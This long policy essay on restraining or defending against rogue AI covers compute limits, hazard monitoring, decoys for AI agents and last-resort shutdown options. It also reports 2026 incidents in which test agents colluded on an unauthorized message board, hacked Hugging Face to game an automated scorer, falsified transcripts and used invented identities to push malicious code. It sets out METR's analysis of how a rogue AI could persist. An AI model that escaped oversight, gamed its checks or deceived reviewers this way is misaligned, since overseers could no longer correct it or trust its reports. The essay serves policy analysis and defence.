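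If many improvements appear only in large runs, a ban on large runs would also slow the research that makes the ban obsolete. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to have this effect, partly because researchers can't easily tell from small experiments which ideas will work at scale. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit, researchers might focus on making better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. A threshold could therefore last longer than the table suggests, but it might not last indefinitely.

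### Training over the internet

Ordinary training needs very fast connections between all the chips. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites can therefore communicate hundreds of times less often and use slower connections.

By 2026 both frontier companies and much smaller groups were publishing improvements to such methods. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights that one of the smaller groups trained over the internet on machines whose owners didn't have to trust one another. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 4×10^23 FLOP. That is far less than frontier models use, but close to the draft treaty's limit.

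Distributed training makes that treaty's exemption for small clusters riskier. One cluster of 16 H100s would need five years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but five clusters could finish it in one year and 20 in three months, if coordination didn't slow them down. The treaty would allow people to own each of these clusters without monitoring. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take about 500 such clusters running for a year, and that many participants would find it hard to keep the run secret.

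Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. DiLoCo normally requires each site to hold a full copy of the model and the numbers used to update it, typically about 16 bytes per weight, so sixteen H100s can hold a model with about 80 billion weights. A lower memory limit would force violators to train smaller models or to split each model across sites, which requires much more communication. Governments could also lower the number of chips allowed, but they would then have to find and inspect many more owners.

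### Barnett's closing window

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, even if they later agreed they should. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new chips | Owners evade monitoring |
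| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; a model that can survive without people gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more states, or the US and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states won't enforce the rules |

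The pathways can reinforce one another. According to Barnett, eight of the 15 could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, after which governments would have to monitor inference as well as training.

He names several trends that could close the window. AI chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Most remain in large American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Companies are also racing to automate AI research, which would make limits on research harder to enforce.

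Barnett admits that none of these pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Because governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it, he concludes that they should act early.

This uncertainty supports some early measures more than others. Barnett recommends tracking chips, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. These steps would have relatively small downsides and could remain useful even if governments still had decades to act. An immediate halt would have much larger downsides, and a government that doesn't know when the point of no return will come also can't tell how much it would lose by waiting another year.

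His definition of a dangerous model is also very broad, because it includes models that people could modify to help build a more dangerous system. Under that definition, governments would have to act well before any AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, and they might disagree about whether they were already too late.

### Falling costs also help the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown agree that costs will fall but draw a less pessimistic conclusion. They distinguish two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) first described for data. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same investment yields better performance, which helps everyone, including the leaders.

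Suppose a leader has a hundred times as much compute as a rival, and the compute needed for any capability falls tenfold a year. The rival can match today's leading model in two years. By then, the leader will have applied the same improvements to its larger supply of chips, so if both keep their spending constant, the rival stays two years behind. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap.

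Pilz and colleagues therefore expect that large developers will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. Governments could focus on those few companies, at least for a time, and use what they learned to prepare everyone else. Those companies could also use their best models to find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

Specialized models can take far less compute to train than general-purpose ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A government that watched only the largest developers could miss a similar model useful for making biological weapons.

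The leaders' advantage can also shrink. When a task has a performance ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits, more compute eventually barely helps and smaller developers catch up. Even then, a leader can run more copies of its model, which helps if defence means searching a vast amount of code. But some defences would need access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation by AI might involve monitoring their private messages. Defending against many actors could therefore require some of the surveillance that distributed defence is meant to avoid.

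### Whether the buffer is long enough

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. She argues for using leading developers' head start to prepare. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox. Controls on large clusters can work for the frontier because it keeps getting more expensive to reach, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so controls on it have to cover more people every year while becoming less effective.

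She compares this to an imaginary world where nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore opposes trying to restrict dangerous capabilities to a few actors indefinitely. She would use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, to secure infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and improve screening of DNA orders. She supports limited delays to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting so that defenders can start sooner.

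The buffer may be much shorter than training costs alone suggest. Toner writes that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop within a couple of years. But actors who can download a model don't have to wait until they can afford to train one. Epoch AI's 2026 figure puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and the UK's AI Security Institute puts them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

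Four months can be enough to fix software if its owners act quickly. In the earlier example of 10,000 water utilities, where half the unpatched utilities installed a patch each week, almost all would be safe well before then. If half installed it each month, 625 would still be vulnerable after four months. Real organizations can be slow to install patches. Two months after Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

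Biological defences take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorized a vaccine almost eleven months later. Although that was exceptionally fast, the wait was still more than twice the average lag of open models, and it doesn't include the time needed to vaccinate most people. Equipping millions of buildings to clean their air could take years.

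These comparisons support Toner's case for preparing early, but they show that the current lag is too short to prepare some defences. Early access for defenders would add some time, and governments could add more by delaying the release of open weights until a particular defence was ready. Such a delay would require control over the few developers with near-frontier models, including Chinese companies, but not over everyone with a computer. It would become less effective as more developers learned to train such models.

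Toner doesn't claim that the buffer would be enough if AI advanced very quickly. She writes that she would not like humanity's chances in a world that faced several new threats within a few years. She also says her argument concerns misuse by people and does not cover AI takeover.

### When a lead doesn't help

A defender's lead matters most when danger depends on relative capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a defender with the better AI can find a flaw first and fix it. The attacker's AI may improve every year without becoming more dangerous, as long as the defender's AI also improves and system owners install the fixes.

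Other dangers depend on how capable an attacker's AI is, regardless of how far ahead the defender's is. If a certain level of AI lets a novice make a pathogen that nobody can treat, having a much better model doesn't make a defender safer unless they can also produce a treatment and get it to people in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In such cases, the lead gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't protect them by itself.

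A lead in AI development is valuable against a rogue system if the leading developers can control stronger AI, because they can use it to find and resist that system. But if every model above a certain level of capability escapes human control, the leading developers can't safely use one for defence, and they will be the first to face the danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a leading developer recognizes such a model and refuses to deploy it, falling costs will let others build one.

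In that case, the leaders could pause, but they would lose their advantage as others caught up. If the leader stopped at 10^26 FLOP, a rival with a hundredth of its compute could reach the same level in about two years at Ho's rate. A longer pause would have to apply to the rival too, and then to smaller developers as costs continued to fall.

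## Watching hazards or watching people

Defenders have to notice a threat before they can stop it, but this doesn't always require watching people. Some monitoring targets the hazard itself, such as testing sewage for pathogens, scanning a network for intruders or measuring a data centre's electricity use. Other monitoring gathers information about identifiable people who aren't suspected of anything, as Bostrom's freedom tag would. If monitoring hazards could detect most threats, defending against rogue AI would need much less of the surveillance that critics of central control fear.

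A simple test is what the watcher learns about someone who has done nothing wrong. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. If the dog stays quiet, its handler learns only that the bag is safe. A guard who opens every bag also sees people's medicines and letters.

False alarms matter too, because if the dog barks at one harmless bag in a hundred, guards will still search 1% of innocent travellers. The freedom tag would fail the test for the same reason, even if its software immediately deleted all ordinary footage. If each of eight billion wearers set off one false alarm every three years, officers would watch about seven million innocent people a day.

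### Reading a city's sewage

Most sewage tests look for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. Center for Health Security (2026) notes that the method could detect engineered threats, and that it has been slower and more expensive than targeted tests but is getting cheaper.

An American network called CASPER already does this. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, it covered twenty cities by October 2025 and typically read about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which serve about 13 million people, or 4% of the US population.

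The method can be very sensitive. In September 2025 a sample from a treatment plant near Chicago contained measles RNA, apparently from one infected person among more than a million. The virus accounted for about 50 of nearly a billion reads. But the sample dated from 14 September and the analysis didn't reveal the virus until 3 October, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre. An outbreak that doubled every three days would grow 80-fold in those 19 days. By March 2026 SecureBio, one of the network's members, had reduced its best time to seven days, in which the same outbreak would grow fivefold. It had detected measles 21 times by then but hadn't assessed how many cases it had missed.

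Cost is a bigger obstacle. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) uses data from earlier studies to estimate how much one site would have to spend each year to detect a virus before it had infected a given share of the population.

| Method and type of virus | Before it infects 1% | Before it infects 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
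| Untargeted, similar to norovirus | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Untargeted, similar to the COVID-19 virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Enriched for known respiratory viruses, similar to the COVID-19 virus | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 100 infections are 0.01% of the population and 10,000 are 1%. Enrichment makes early detection affordable by concentrating the genetic material of about 40 known viruses, but it may make the test worse at finding unexpected ones. A new engineered virus could therefore be among the most expensive to catch early. The ranges are wide partly because sewers vary and laboratories use different methods, so a city can't easily predict what its own system would cost.

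Sewage from a million people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, though it does contain human DNA, which analysts should delete. It can also point to a particular workplace. SecureBio's software, which flags sequences that look engineered, once found a harmless engineered virus that came from vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. The laboratory had done nothing wrong, and the analysts learned only that an engineered virus had reached the sewer, which is what they were looking for.

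### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake target that no honest user has a reason to touch. In a trial that began in 2024, the non-profit Palisade Research put servers online that looked easy to hack. The servers contained hidden instructions that a language model might obey but a person or a simple script would ignore. The researchers also timed the replies, because a model usually answers faster than a person. In three months they recorded more than eight million hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. That number is too old to show how common such agents are now, but the trial showed that defenders can look for them without watching anyone else.

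Companies can also leave fake passwords among real ones and set an alarm to go off when someone tries a fake. If a share d of the passwords is fake and an intruder tries k at random, the chance of an alarm is 1 − (1 − d)^k. With 10% fakes and 20 attempts, the chance is 88%. A capable AI might recognize and avoid the fakes, which would make an alarm considerably less likely.

Anomaly detection software learns how agents normally behave and flags departures, such as an agent copying a huge file to an unfamiliar server, so it needs no bait. But harmless behaviour is so common that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will have 1,000 false alarms to check every day.

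Anomaly detection also intrudes on privacy more than a decoy does. On a shared network, the software needs a record of what everyone normally does, including employees. A company can reduce this intrusion by giving its agents separate accounts and monitoring only those, but the records will still include any private messages that people ask the agents to read.

### Finding data centres from outside

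Satellite photographs can show a large data centre's buildings, power connections and cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate its power use by counting the cooling units. Infrared images can show its waste heat, and electricity companies can find the same sites from their own records. A site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, is hard to miss. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as many ordinary factories, so an inspector might have to go inside to tell them apart.

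Electricity records can also reveal a lot about people. Trask and colleagues warn that detailed smart meter readings can show when people are home and even which television channel they are watching. But a search for data centres needs only the monthly totals of customers who use more than, say, one megawatt, which is far more than any ordinary home uses. Whether a search using smart meters passes the test therefore depends on which readings the electricity company hands over.

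### Four hard cases

Many monitoring systems look for a hazard but have to examine people or their belongings to find it. Customer checks at cloud companies, for example, require honest customers to answer the same questions as everyone else. Buterin counts such checks as a harm, and he favours making users liable partly because companies would then have less reason to impose them. Limiting the checks to very large customers would spare nearly everyone and mostly affect businesses, but it would miss someone who rented a few chips to run a dangerous model that already existed.

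Screening DNA orders comes closer to hazard monitoring. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones and asks about the customer only if it finds a match. Since the supplier has to read the sequence to make it, an honest customer usually gives up little extra privacy. But someone could order harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers and join them. To catch this, suppliers would have to compare their records of each customer's orders, which would bring screening closer to watching people.

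Inspecting internet traffic is more intrusive. Even if inspectors can't read encrypted messages, they can see who is communicating, when and how much. Records like these can show that someone is having an affair or receiving chemotherapy. Inspectors looking for distributed training could limit themselves to traffic between large computing sites, but then they would miss training on home computers.

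Some people object to such records even if nobody looks at them. Schneier (2019), in *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age*, quotes Cegłowski's case for "ambient privacy", the idea that the small details of daily life should not be remembered. This objection points to a weakness in the test, which is based only on what a watcher learns. The objection is much stronger against a log of one household's internet use than against a sample of a whole city's sewage.

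Interviewing AI researchers counts as watching people, and software can't stop an interviewer from remembering what an honest researcher says about their colleagues. Governments could limit the questions and let researchers bring a lawyer. They could also rely more on confidential channels for whistleblowers, which leave researchers alone unless they have something to report, though members of a loyal team may still choose not to report what they know.

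### Learning only what is needed

Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose and nothing else. They describe three obstacles:

- Someone who receives a copy of information can use it for anything.
- It is often hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driving licence that proves its owner is old enough to enter a bar also shows their other details.
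- An overseer appointed to prevent misuse must see the information too, and then somebody has to watch the overseer.

Secure multiparty computation, which Goertzel would use to protect an AGI network, can help with all three because the parties never have to show one another their data. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer who uses more than 10^24 FLOP, and a customer divides a training run among three companies to stay below the limit. The companies can calculate the customer's total use without revealing their sales to one another. In the example below, one unit is 10^21 FLOP, so the limit is 1,000 units.

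1. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, ignoring multiples of 10,000. Company A splits 450 into 7,212, 1,905 and 1,333, which add up to 10,450.
2. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other companies. Neither can work out the original figure from the number it receives.
3. Each company adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the result, again ignoring multiples of 10,000.
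4. Anyone can add the three announced results to get the customer's total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from A | 7,212 | 1,905 | 1,333 | 450 |
| Numbers from B | 2,640 | 6,018 | 1,722 | 380 |
| Numbers from C | 4,105 | 3,377 | 2,818 | 300 |
| Announced result | 3,957 | 1,300 | 5,873 | 1,130 |

The total exceeds the limit even though each company's share is well below it. A company that has never dealt with the customer enters zero, so the others don't learn who its customers are.

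Trask and colleagues call this protection input privacy, and they list four other components that a complete system may need. Output privacy means that nobody can work out the underlying data from the answer. The example lacks this because two companies that pooled their figures could subtract them from the total to find the third company's figure. A longer calculation could reveal only whether the customer was over the limit. Input verification would stop a company from entering a false figure, perhaps by requiring signed readings from its billing system. Output verification would show that everyone had done the calculation correctly. Flow governance determines who can change the limit or ask a different question.

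Even with all five, the companies would need to know that they were dealing with the same customer. Someone using three false names would go undetected unless the companies checked identities, so cryptography can narrow customer checks but not replace them.

Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, argues that such methods justify cautious optimism about privacy. He thinks that over the past two centuries technology has given people more privacy from their neighbours and families but less from governments and companies. One reason for the loss is that information is "lumpy", so an institution that needs one fact often has to collect many others. AI could sometimes provide the needed fact without revealing the rest. Software for airport body scanners, for example, replaces a detailed image of the traveller's body with a cartoon that shows only where a weapon might be. If AI analysed the data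 while it stayed encrypted, no official would need to see it.

Garfinkel says this hope depends on technical progress, because the cryptographic methods he describes were too slow and expensive for most uses. He expected AI to reduce privacy in the near term, partly because it can infer a lot from little data. In one study he cites, a model given about 300 of a person's Facebook likes predicted their personality about as well as their spouse could. An authority that collected only a few facts might therefore still learn much more from them than people expected.

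Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks and still protect people's liberties at least as well as today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which would work only if good actors built all the powerful systems.

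Nielsen thinks surveillance systems could be much improved, though he doesn't offer a design. His reason is that past systems had little outside oversight, rarely shared the work among people with different motives and often faced no effective competition. He is also surprised that Apple and other companies have done so little harm with far more information than the Stasi had. That comparison is only mildly encouraging, since Apple has competitors and can't imprison its customers. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends towards monopoly. That would make competition between surveillance systems hard to preserve, so competing auditors might be more realistic.

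### What hazard monitors miss

Sewage monitoring detects a pathogen only after it has infected people, and a decoy on the public internet detects an AI agent only after it has escaped. Whether that is too late depends on how fast defenders can respond. Checks on DNA orders and large data centres can work earlier, but only against threats that depend on such orders or facilities.

A model that is already running is harder to find. A server with eight H100s can run a large open model and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so no satellite or electricity company would notice it. Supporters of hazard monitoring can reply that the model has to affect the outside world to do harm, and that defenders can watch the networks, laboratories and banks it would have to use. This works against a model that breaks into servers or orders DNA, but not against one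 that quietly helps its owner plan an attack or waits until people trust it with more power.

Preventive policing could fill part of this gap by watching the owner, but not if the model had escaped.

### Keeping a narrow search narrow

Any monitoring can also expand beyond its original purpose. *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater* describes how sewage monitoring began with viruses such as polio and later came to include medicines and illegal drugs. Samples can also come from smaller and smaller groups. During the 2022 World Athletics Championships in Oregon, health officials tested sewage at several points around Eugene, including near hotels and the university campus. A sample from one building reveals much more about its occupants than a sample from a whole city. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*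 (Kohle, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) lists not needing ethical approval as one advantage of using sewage, but an ethics committee might therefore never review a decision to test for new things or sample smaller groups.

A rule with a fixed threshold can cover more activity over time even if nobody changes it. In 1972 American regulators set the threshold above which banks had to report cash transactions at $10,000, and they left it there for more than fifty years while inflation reduced its real value. A fixed compute threshold for customer checks would similarly cover more customers as chips got cheaper. Legislators could prevent this by making the threshold rise automatically, but the checks might then miss dangerous models that had become cheaper to train.

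Requiring several independent bodies to approve any new search can make narrow monitoring harder to expand. Those bodies might still approve one in a crisis, so the physical design of the monitoring system matters too. Someone who wanted to use a wastewater treatment plant's sampler to investigate one household would have to install new equipment near the house, which people might notice and challenge, while someone with access to everyone's internet traffic would need only a new search term.

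## Preventing rogue AI or detecting and stopping it

Sewage tests and decoys reveal a threat only once it exists, so relying on them works only if people can still stop a rogue AI after it gets loose. The other strategy is to keep anyone from creating one.

To prevent rogue AI, inspectors have to find every dangerous project before it produces a working model, including projects that nobody has reason to suspect. They have some time to do this. A secret site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about a month for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors who found the site within that month could stop the run. Defenders who respond only after an AI goes rogue can ignore projects that never cause trouble, but they have to find and contain the rogue system quickly, before it becomes unstoppable.

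### The response-time condition

Defenders succeed if

detection time + decision time + containment time < time until the system is unstoppable

Detection time runs from the system's escape until somebody notices. Decision time covers working out what the system is, where it is running and who has the authority to act. Containment time covers shutting down its copies and checking that none are left. Defenders cannot stop the system when it can replace copies faster than they can remove them.

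Suppose a rogue AI starts on eight stolen servers and doubles that number every three days, and defenders can't cope with more than about 8,000. The AI reaches that limit after ten doublings, or 30 days. In general, if it starts with m servers, doubles every d days and becomes unstoppable at M servers, defenders have d × log₂(M/m) days to stop it. All the times in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Containment | Total | Time until unstoppable | Stopped? |
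|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three days | 10 days | 5 days | 7 days | 22 days | 30 days | Yes |
| Doubles every two days | 10 days | 5 days | 7 days | 22 days | 20 days | No |
| Doubles every two days, but a decoy reveals it early | 5 days | 5 days | 7 days | 17 days | 20 days | Yes |
| Doubles every three days, but governments dispute whose it is | 10 days | 21 days | 7 days | 38 days | 30 days | No |

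Hardening computers would slow the system's spread and give defenders more time to respond. A rehearsed plan would help them decide faster. Containment also has to be nearly complete. If defenders shut down 990 of 1,000 servers, the system could spread from the remaining ten back to 1,000 in about 20 days at the slower rate.

Defenders may have less time than the table suggests. If the system helped someone release a pathogen on day five, shutting down every copy on day 22 would not undo the release. But rapid growth is hard to hide, because the system would have to rent or break into thousands of servers. A more cautious system might stay small for months, leaving fewer clues but giving defenders more time to find it.

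Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar test for military AI. People have control only if they can prevent, interrupt or contain a system's unauthorized actions in the time available. That time must also be enough to confirm that an order to stop has worked, because one program may acknowledge the order while another carries on with the cancelled task. For events that move faster than people can act, the article recommends setting limits in advance that the AI can't change.

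*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the latter, it recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI has less to attack. So even people who rely on responding to rogue AI have to do much of their work before an AI escapes.

### How a rogue system could persist

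Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR analysed in 2024 how a rogue AI might survive without its developer. It would first have to obtain its own weights, perhaps after someone stole or published them. It would then have to earn money, obtain chips, run more copies of itself and keep the authorities from shutting them down. They found no decisive barrier. If rogue systems took 5% of the money criminals make from fraudulent business emails, for example, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

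At 2025 prices, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, or 400 servers that could each run a large open model. The AI would still have to pay for electricity and find people or front companies to take delivery of the machines and house them. Each transaction would give a bank, chip dealer or landlord a chance to notice something wrong. Like smuggled chips, the machines would be harder to find at many small sites than at one large one.

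The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on separate tasks that self-replication would involve, such as obtaining money and computing power. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI ran these tests in simplified environments and thought the models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete a chain of tasks while others tried to stop them. A system with a 60% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five about 8% of the time. But ten independent attempts would give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, so the 8% figure is reassuring only if a failed attempt alerts defenders.

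Researchers have also had models copy themselves from one server to another. Futurism notes that the servers in that study had deliberate weaknesses for the models to find, and quotes a commentator who knew of no language model that had spread this way outside a test.

METR studied the danger again in early 2026, focusing on rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the permission of the company that owns them. It concluded that such a deployment would not survive a high-priority effort to shut it down, according to Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A company also has to discover a deployment before it can shut it down, and incidents later that year showed that discovery could take a long time.

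### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

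| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Signs of unauthorized communication between agents are visible inside OpenAI |
| 8 July | The tests begin, and agents start the message board that evening |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs have ended, and the attack subsides |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
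| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). War on the Rocks reports that the company did not understand the significance of the agents' communication until a cybersecurity alert in July led to a wider investigation.

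Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realized that its own agents were the attackers. The attack had in any case died down on 12 July, partly because it had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer, and partly because the agents coordinating it had reached the end of their runs.

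The agents began the attack about two and a half days after their first message, while OpenAI took twelve days from that message to identify them. OpenAI could still end the agents' runs. If they had copied their weights to computers elsewhere, it could not have done so, and they would have had twelve days to spread before OpenAI found out.

Other cases took even longer to discover. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, until weeks afterwards. In July, Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and found intrusions dating back to April.

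AISI responded faster when its own tests went wrong. It was also testing agents' hacking skills in July, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm. The agents had already acted by the time AISI noticed, so the hour measures only how long containment took.

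### What the incidents can and can't show

Advocates of prevention can point out that OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, overlooked its agents' behaviour for about two months. The agents also cooperated in large numbers, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) argues for a kill switch because OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

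Supporters of distributed defence can point out that the defenders who stopped the damage didn't need permission from a central authority. Hugging Face closed its own accounts, an individual maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI shut down its own machines. Hugging Face acted before it knew who the attacker was. These cases support having many defenders who can act alone, but the evidence would be stronger if the agents had been trying to survive.

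The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score, and an agent with that aim has little reason to copy its weights or stay hidden for months. They also ran with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the 10 runs out of 122 in which its agents exceeded their instructions don't show how often ordinary commercial agents do.

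Known incidents also make detection look more reliable than it is, because they exclude those that nobody noticed. Even the records of known incidents can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the falsified parts could also have misled a person reading the transcripts. Investigators therefore need records that the agents can't alter, such as logs kept by the networks and accounts the agents used.

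The incidents also don't show what the same agents would have done with different goals or more opportunity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants investigators to answer, along with whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and his two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of events. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove confidential information from their report. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

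### Planning for control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, when neither its operator nor an adversary told it to. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition.

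The agencies adapted NIST's existing procedures for cyberattacks. They recommend that an organization:

- notify anyone the incident affects
- preserve the evidence
- share appropriate information with others
- check that containment has worked before resuming the activity

These steps could reduce the time it takes to detect a rogue AI and decide what to do about it. For example, if OpenAI had told other companies in May what it was seeing, they might have known what to look for in July. But the steps create no legal duty to report, and they mainly concern agents in training and testing. They also don't cover a system that someone releases deliberately. Investigators would treat that as an ordinary attack, even if the system later escaped its owner's control.

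CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice in May on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach its systems. The drills should cover agents working as a team, since testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. A drill only shows whether an organization can stop agents it knows about on systems it controls.

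Governments would face a harder decision if rogue agents attacked many countries at once. The research organization RAND had participants play senior American officials in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, says that one of their main needs in shaping the international response was reliable evidence of who or what was behind the attack. A government that blamed a rival state for a rogue AI's actions might retaliate against the country whose help it needed to shut down the servers. In July, even the company that had launched the agents took days to recognize them, and it had no reason to suspect a foreign enemy.

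### Last resorts

AI companies are building kill switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what the United States could do if such switches failed. It assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It examines three options that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

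A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless metal building would weaken the field tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection. One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

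The pulses might destroy much of the power grid, along with computers and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold worldwide. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power instead and do much less damage.

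**A global internet shutdown.** This could keep the AI from spreading and stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop directing traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the root servers, which underpin the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American, so this is more practical. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
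- People could physically disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry the traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting every connection would be impossible in the time available, because there are over 1,000 exchanges, more than 600 active or planned cables, and many private and satellite links.

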